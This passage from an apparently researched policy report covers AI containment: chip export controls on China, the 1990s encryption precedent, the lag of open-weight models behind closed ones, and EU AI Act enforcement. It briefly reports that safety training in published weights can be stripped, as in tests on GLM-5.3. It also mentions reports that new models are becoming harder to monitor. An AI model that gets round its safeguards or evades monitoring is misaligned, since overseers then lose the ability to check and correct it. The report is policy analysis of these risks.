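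These objections are strong against export controls meant to lock a rival out permanently, but weaker against controls meant only to delay it, and the commentary concedes that controls can do the latter. The length of the delay depends on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that both sides learn them at the same time. A rival with a third of the leader's computing power can then match the leader's current model in one year, a rival with a ninth in two years, and a rival with a twenty-seventh in three. Each extra year of delay requires cutting the rival's computing power to a third of what it would otherwise be, so the first year is by far the easiest to gain.

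### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that blocking them helps Chinese chipmakers. A developer who uses Nvidia's chips learns Nvidia's software and sends the company money that might otherwise have funded research at a Chinese competitor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months on these grounds. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

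Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that denying China the best chips achieves less than it once might have if future progress comes mainly from useful applications and ever larger models bring little further improvement. The argument depends on that forecast, so someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept the rest of it and still oppose selling China the chips.

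But people who depend on American chips don't necessarily depend on American AI. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular in the world, and that many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips.

Beijing's reaction offers evidence for both sides. Chinese officials did not want to rely on American technology, so they held back chips that their own companies wanted. This suggests they think the dependence would be real, but it also means the United States cannot create it just by offering to sell.

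### Did the controls limit Chinese computing power?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that in 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The gap in computing power is wider because the American chips are better on average. But we can't tell from these totals how many chips China would have had without the controls. American companies might have bought more than Chinese ones anyway, since they spend more on data centres.

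CSIS also thinks that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China had access to about 100,000 chips, enough for a training run on the scale of a leading US one. That is only about 2 percent of China's total. Export controls can therefore leave a country far behind overall without stopping its best laboratory from competing.

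For the same reason, smuggling matters more than its share of the total suggests. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. The median would be about 3 percent of China's chips, but enough for a frontier training run if one buyer could collect them all.

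Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model, known for its low cost, on about 2,000 chips with slower chip-to-chip communication, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. V3 is therefore better evidence of the gap that BIS left open until 2023 than of what a strict control would achieve.

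Prices also point to a shortage. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. The Blackwell price reflects the American ban, but Beijing's import limits probably explain much of the rise for the H200, which the United States had agreed to sell. Chinese companies also turned to weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million graphics cards that complied with US rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

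The controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China but did not prevent serious work there. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, concludes that people will get around any single point of control. The institute would add others, including limits on access to finished models. These limits matter more as open-weight models improve, because a country that can download a good model needs fewer chips to benefit from AI.

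### Did they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang says that the controls backfired by creating competitors, and some evidence supports this. Brookings reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu built its open-weight model GLM-5 entirely with domestic chips, and that the model can code about as well as recent American ones. Beijing is also pressing companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model) and to keep the scarce H200s for training. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports the wider worry that broad restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance without measurably improving security.

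China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the controls began in October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plan a year later. The controls gave Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips, but also took away much of the foreign equipment needed to make good ones. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the controls. In November 2026, four years after the first rules, Reuters still described Nvidia's H200 as more capable than the Chinese alternatives, although it was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

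Beijing kept pushing domestic chips even after it was offered H200s. If being denied chips had been the main cause of China's drive for self-reliance, the offer should have weakened it. This could mean that the controls had already done lasting damage to trust, or that China would have pursued independence whatever Washington did. I don't think the evidence can show which explanation is right.

### What the controls cost American firms

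The best-known estimate comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared the share prices of US suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with what movements in the wider market would predict. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value altogether, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many also stopped selling to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they made up for the lost sales with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

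The study covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so the $130 billion does not measure the cost of the AI chip rules. The figure is also based on share prices, which reflect what investors expected at the time. AI chips have since become so scarce that losing a customer may now cost a chipmaker much less. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, answered that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If she is right, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a data centre in Malaysia goes to one in Texas, and the Malaysian company bears the cost.

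Retaliation can hurt firms that don't sell chips. China has responded to American controls by requiring licences to export rare earths and other critical minerals, which manufacturers need for many products. After the November rule, its commerce ministry promised further, unspecified countermeasures.

### Who bears the restriction

The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers based on their relationship with the United States. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could have bought chips with few limits. About 20 countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would have remained largely unable to buy them. All other countries would have needed special authorisation to import more than roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years.

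The middle tier included most developing countries and some close partners of the United States. Ten European Union members were in the top tier, and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle. The basic limit was the same for every country in the middle tier, so India would have had the same allowance as Iceland. A cap that might never have affected a small country could have limited a large, poor country's plans for decades of growth.

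The rule of November 2026 restricts fewer countries but distinguishes more sharply between companies within them, based on nationality. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur without the licence that a Malaysian competitor has to request. Smugglers might well find it harder to use a large American company, so nationality may be a rough guide to risk, but honest Malaysian firms also have to request a licence every time they order chips.

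Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds effects beyond those five countries. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. Israel, a close American partner, is outside the groups of countries whose chip designers can qualify as "authorized", so designers based there face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

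In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, his administration's alternative to denying countries chips. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications for a particular country or region, and the department selects which proposals to promote. The chosen groups can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but still need any export licences the law requires.

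For a country in the old middle tier, this may be much better than a cap. A health ministry that could not afford a data centre might get one with American financing, along with software for its clinics. The offer also serves the strategy of dependence that has worked poorly with China, since a government that buys everything from one country's suppliers will find it expensive to switch. After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, such a buyer knows that Washington can withdraw a service overnight.

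### A dangerous export at a price

Charging for permission to export chips fits poorly with the usual reason for export controls, which is national security. If a chip would help China's military threaten the United States, giving the Treasury a share of the price does not reduce that threat. A security law is an odd basis for charging Nvidia when the chip poses no such threat.

An economist might defend the charge as a tax on harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip sells for $30,000 and each one sold to China does $5,000 of expected damage to American security. A 25 percent charge would raise $7,500 per chip, more than the expected damage, and deter buyers who have little use for the chip. This reasoning works for factory smoke, where each tonne does a little harm, but works badly if the main danger comes when one laboratory collects enough chips for a frontier training run, because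 the first chips then do almost no harm and later ones do much more. Japan or Taiwan might also bear part of the damage without receiving any of the money.

The other H200 conditions are easier to justify as security measures. A volume cap limits how far China can catch up, and buyer checks can keep chips from the Chinese military. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. If that is accurate, the case-by-case review may have been less careful than the conditions imply.

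Business Standard argues that most recent trade restrictions that governments justified by security were really mercantilism, the use of trade policy to enrich one's own country, but that it is too soon to assume the same of restrictions on AI. The payments make the suspicion of mercantilism harder to dismiss because they give the government a financial stake in selling more chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A 25 percent share of sales on that scale would give the government $600 million a quarter, which it would lose if it decided that the chips were too dangerous to export.

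## Open-weight models and how long containment lasts

Chip controls are much less effective once someone has trained a dangerous model and published its weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. That attempt is over, so its results are easier to judge.

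### The encryption precedent

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 American law listed strong encryption as a munition, mainly because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A company could export ordinary software fairly easily if it weakened the encryption, usually to a 40-bit key, which has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion. American customers could get 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values because each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key used by Netscape's browser by trying values for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

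The controls cost American firms sales, because foreign buyers had good reason to prefer a product with full-strength encryption. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council thought a reasonable minimum for the business affected was a few hundred million dollars a year. Firms also had to maintain two versions of the same product or sell the weak one to everyone, including Americans, as some did.

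Strong encryption spread anyway. The mathematics was in textbooks, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Supporters of PGP, a free email encryption program, printed its source code as a book, which the rules let them export. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the book back into working software. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption to protect their customers. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export retail products of any key length to most countries after a single technical review.

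The weak versions remained in use after the rules ended, because web servers and browsers kept their export-grade options so that they could still connect to old software. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that made a modern browser and a website use an export-grade key. Breaking one took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing, and over a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. A related attack, Logjam, followed in May. Americans were as exposed as anyone else, although the rules were meant to weaken only foreigners' security.

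A good programmer could write strong encryption at home from published papers, so encryption controls had no real bottleneck to act on. Nobody can train a frontier model at home, and for a while only one or two companies may have a given ability, so AI containment can buy time that encryption controls could not. Encryption is also mainly used for defence, so weakening it mostly hurt people who needed protection, whereas a model that is good at hacking helps attackers as well. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, though, the model is a file that anyone who has it can pass on, much like PGP.

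### Why nobody can take weights back

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor the model, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can run their copies on private machines that no one monitors, so AISI calls the open release of a model with dangerous abilities "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

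Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains after its weights are released. But that training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can change it. Anthropic tested this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened the model's refusals and that the model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

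A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill. This is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, but removing hacking material is hard to do without making the model a worse programmer.

### How far behind are open models?

Restricting access to the best closed models protects people only until open models catch up, which takes a matter of months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the strongest open models had trailed the strongest closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

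Open models may trail closed ones by a different amount in hacking, so AISI measured that lag separately. On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It was further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, where it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

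AISI warns against projecting this forward. The closed models it used for comparison were from February 2026 or earlier, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later made unusually large jumps. GLM-5.2's results do not show how quickly open developers would repeat those jumps. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

Tests of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 gave partial evidence in August of how long containment lasts. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier as too dangerous to sell. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader index of cyber skills. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has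 an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. The broader index is a more reliable guide to overall skill, but the Chrome result may matter more to an attacker who needs only that skill.

The measured gap also depends on test design. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. The public benchmarks seem to understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The analysis adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports an estimate by CAISI, the US testing centre, that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is about eight months behind. AISI had found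 it only five months behind on the short hacking tasks.

### Distillation

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on a leading model's answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale, in breach of the developers' terms of use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026.

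According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's uneven abilities fit the distillation accusation. The model topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Distillation would produce roughly this pattern, because American companies answer ordinary programming questions freely but block many requests for attacks. The pattern is weak evidence, though, because it would also appear if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking.

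DeepSeek faced similar accusations in 2025. In material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model, it wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained text OpenAI's models had produced. Developers also routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. And it is awkward for American developers to complain about copying when several of them are defending lawsuits over training on books and articles without permission.

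Restricting access to a model also makes it harder to distill. A laboratory can question a model that is on general sale, but it could question Mythos Preview only through an approved partner. Distillation from Mythos Preview is therefore an unlikely explanation for GLM-5.3's result on the Chrome benchmark. Z.ai may have learned from other closed models or worked out much of the method itself. Stopping distillation completely would probably make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, but nobody knows by how much.

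### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and asks what to do in the meantime. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

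Toner begins by noting that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can keep watching the largest data centres if it wants to limit how many companies work at the frontier, but to stop terrorists from ever getting a model that can attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more computers as less hardware is needed. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium each year. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

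An example with invented numbers shows how the buffer works. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, maintainers repair 1,500 a month, and an open model with the same skill appears after four months. By then maintainers have repaired 6,000 flaws, and attackers can look for the other 4,000. A fifth month of delay would leave 2,500. Doubling the repair rate instead would let maintainers finish about three weeks before the open model appears. The table shows how many flaws remain for other combinations.

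| Repairs per month | 4-month buffer | 5-month buffer | 6-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of repairs is the monthly rate multiplied by the number of months, so making the buffer 25 percent longer does as much good as making repairs 25 percent faster. The better choice is whichever is less of a burden. At 500 repairs a month, an extra month of delay is hardly worthwhile. Each new ability also requires another delay, which makes everyone who would have used the model wait again, while a larger repair workforce is still there when the next model arrives.

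This favours spending on defence, but early support went mostly to finding flaws rather than fixing them. When Anthropic started Project Glasswing, it promised free use of a flaw-finding model worth 25 times what it donated to open-source groups that help fix flaws, and maintainers soon fell behind. But money can't quickly double the repair rate. A volunteer who knows an old code library may take months to train a second person, and until then only a longer delay may help.

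The example also overstates the defenders' position by counting a flaw as harmless once maintainers have fixed it, even though users still have to install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so the time from publication to installation now matters as much as the time from discovery to fix.

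Toner supports limited delays, such as keeping a new model private for months before anyone releases an open equivalent. She would also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities before they appear, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice. She doubts that this will always be enough, because several threats might arrive within a year or two, or a new technique might suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

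### Resilience, and what openness offers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more opposed to containment than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make society resilient to misuse, because limits on who may have advanced AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failure could harm everyone. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much to prevent misuse. A model has no information about whether a request for a persuasive email comes from a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider can see that the same message went to a million strangers from a new address, so it is better placed to filter out fraud.

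*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares controlling AI models to nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The essay argues that a state that tried to control AI models as tightly could cause surveillance and conflict on a similar scale, and would have no bottleneck as dependable as enriched uranium.

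*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience and limits on models as complements. It sorts protective measures by whether they help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. Against a fraud campaign, for instance, a bank could refuse suspicious new accounts, delay large transfers and refund the victims, all without knowing which model the fraudster used.

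Open models have benefits that hosted models can't fully match. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model later. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, needs direct access to the weights. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its defence after OpenAI's July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

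Open models also compete on price. According to R&D World (2026), in June 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Attackers pay the lower price too. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The gains from open-weight models may matter most to people in countries without a frontier laboratory. Two days after the US order against Anthropic's models, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The city could not have trained a frontier model itself, but it got one it could adapt, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off its copy. Work on Rio's model, and on one that Z.ai released a day earlier, almost certainly began before the order, though Lawfare,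 a legal publication, presents the two releases as the market's answer to it.

Openness can also create another kind of dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's open-weight models to the telecom equipment that Huawei spread around the world. Chinese companies give away the weights and sell services around them. Rio's existing copy will keep working, but a user who wants next year's improvements depends on Alibaba to publish them.

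### Harms without a patch

Resilience works best when a defence can spread as fast as an attack. This is sometimes possible in software, where one patch may protect millions of machines. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that attackers have the advantage even in software, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous abilities at all.

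Biological attacks are much harder to defend against. If a model helped someone release a new pathogen, doctors would have no equivalent of a software update to send out. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to manufacture, and people would die in the meantime. *Unleashing AI for Peace*, published by the Arms Control Association, warns that it is impossible to detect someone using a capable model on local hardware to work on a chemical or biological weapon. A developer that keeps the weights private can at least see a suspicious series of questions.

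Toner proposes preparing defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. These would also help against natural epidemics, but they would take years to build, and open models lag closed ones by months. The backlog example assumes a harm made up of 10,000 small pieces, so each month of work removes some of it. A half-finished stockpile would likewise protect some people when a pandemic starts, but a vaccine has to be fully developed before it protects anyone.

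So the case for withholding weights is much stronger for biological skills than for hacking skills. Withholding them would also affect fewer users, because most programmers and businesses would never notice that a model knew little about making viruses more dangerous, though some vaccine researchers would. R&D World reports that OpenAI restricted access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 over biosecurity concerns. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon have biological abilities that could do real harm.

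### China considers limits on its own models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's decisions now affect how long any American restriction lasts. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of some technologies, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. It would require licences to export others, including the core technology of the most advanced models.

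ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that core technology includes weights, and that a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

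By 20 October, no published Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs were about a fifth of that size. Four models had passed the second threshold.

The two thresholds differ so much because Chinese laboratories save computing power with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the first threshold. If it used all 2 trillion parameters on every token, it would need 3.6 × 10^26 and easily exceed that threshold. A threshold based on total parameters covers the mixture-of-experts model too, though a laboratory could avoid it by limiting the model to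 1.9 trillion.

The draft leaves the future of open release unclear. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. It also describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a condition ChinaTalk does not mention. Chinese companies could still serve foreign customers through websites and apps. ChinaTalk says the exemption for published models creates a perverse incentive, because a company can escape the rule by releasing its next model before the rule takes effect. In the meantime, exporters must register covered exports with the commerce ministry. The consultation closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the scope as unsettled.

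Some companies became more careful without waiting for a final rule. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported on 17 November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had made their new models less capable of cyberattacks. Giving everyone a weaker model looks a little like export-grade encryption, but these companies were trying to keep the defensive skills. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called the approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

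China's commerce ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), also cites Chinese analysts who want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. Of these aims, only preventing misuse is a concern that all countries share. A July column in Business Standard argued that the prospect of limits suggested genuine security fears, because Beijing would be giving up some of the economic power it had gained from cheap models. The draft's treatment of solar panel technology in the same list points more towards protecting industry, so security and industrial protection are probably both motives.

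Foreign developers would bear much of the burden. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Qwen would face uncertainty over future releases. Those businesses had no more say in the Chinese draft than European banks had in the American order of June. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so.

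### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Controls are most effective before publication, when a licence requirement would decide whether the weights are released at all. But the US government can impose one only on companies within its reach, and the Chinese government decides for Z.ai and Moonshot.

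American policy has mostly left open models alone, much as EU law exempts them from some of its duties. Just Security defends this approach, arguing that export controls on open models would leak, because they would try to keep public information from particular people, and would reduce American influence abroad. It favors assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. That could still mean withholding a model's weights from everyone, not just foreigners, if the model has serious biological capabilities.

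Controls can also target what developers need to build the next model, mainly chips. According to another Just Security article, restrictions on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but they are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when open releases let developers on every continent build on each other's work.

After a model's weights are published, the hardware needed to run it still limits who can use it for a while. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 15 of them just to hold the model. Few criminals own such a machine, and most would have to rent one, so cloud companies could check who is renting. Stolen accounts and careless providers would weaken those checks, and the checks would stop mattering once small models caught up. Epoch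 AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. If open models arrive four to seven months after the frontier, the checks would matter for another five to eight months at most.

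## Binding law in the European Union and US states

The US government has contained AI mostly through executive orders, private letters and a framework it will not publish, while the European Union has passed a published statute, the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until 2028. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter regulates the general-purpose models behind many of those uses. California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws aimed at the largest developers.

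### Duties for the largest models

A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Anyone who offers one in the EU, including a foreign company, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.

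Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their unusual abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate.

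A well-funded start-up could afford to train a model that reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip achieves 40 percent of its top speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, the training takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million, plus the cost of staff, experiments and failed runs. The price falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more companies. The Act therefore instructs the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes.

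A count of operations can also miss efficient models. The mixture-of-experts design that Chinese laboratories favour can keep even a model with 2 trillion parameters just under the European threshold. The Commission would then have to designate the model for the obligations tied to that threshold to apply.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developer of a systemic-risk model must do. It has to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. The last duty helps directly with containment. The developer does not need permission before a release, unlike under the American bill that would let the NSA impose changes first.

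The law is less clear about unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are put on the market, yet developers must assess risks that arise during development. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company whose unreleased model escaped during a test could still argue that the duties did not yet apply to it.

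Free open-source models are exempt from the EU's documentation duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. A model loses the exemption if it has systemic risk. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest published Chinese models are at roughly twice the European threshold for systemic risk. Some of the duties suit open models badly, because protecting weights from theft is pointless after publication and a developer can't easily report incidents on machines it can't monitor. The US review framework doesn't apply to open-weight models at all.

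### The Code of Practice and those who refused

The Act leaves open how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but one that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

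OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta must still comply with the Act and can choose its own methods, but without the code it lacks the easiest way to prove that they are good enough.

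### Large fines and a small staff

The Commission could not fine model developers during the first year of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million for any company with turnover of up to €500 million. For a start-up with €10 million in turnover, that maximum is more than a year's revenue, although the Commission can set a lower fine.

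The Commission's AI Office began by sending two sets of requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate training summaries. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

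The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the new enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, but much of what it knows still comes from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

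These questions followed up on incidents that had already made headlines. Uuk also covers an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, including removing a model from the market. Until the EU can verify such claims, the Commission has a right to answers under the Act but little ability to check them.

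### Fundamental rights and the security exception

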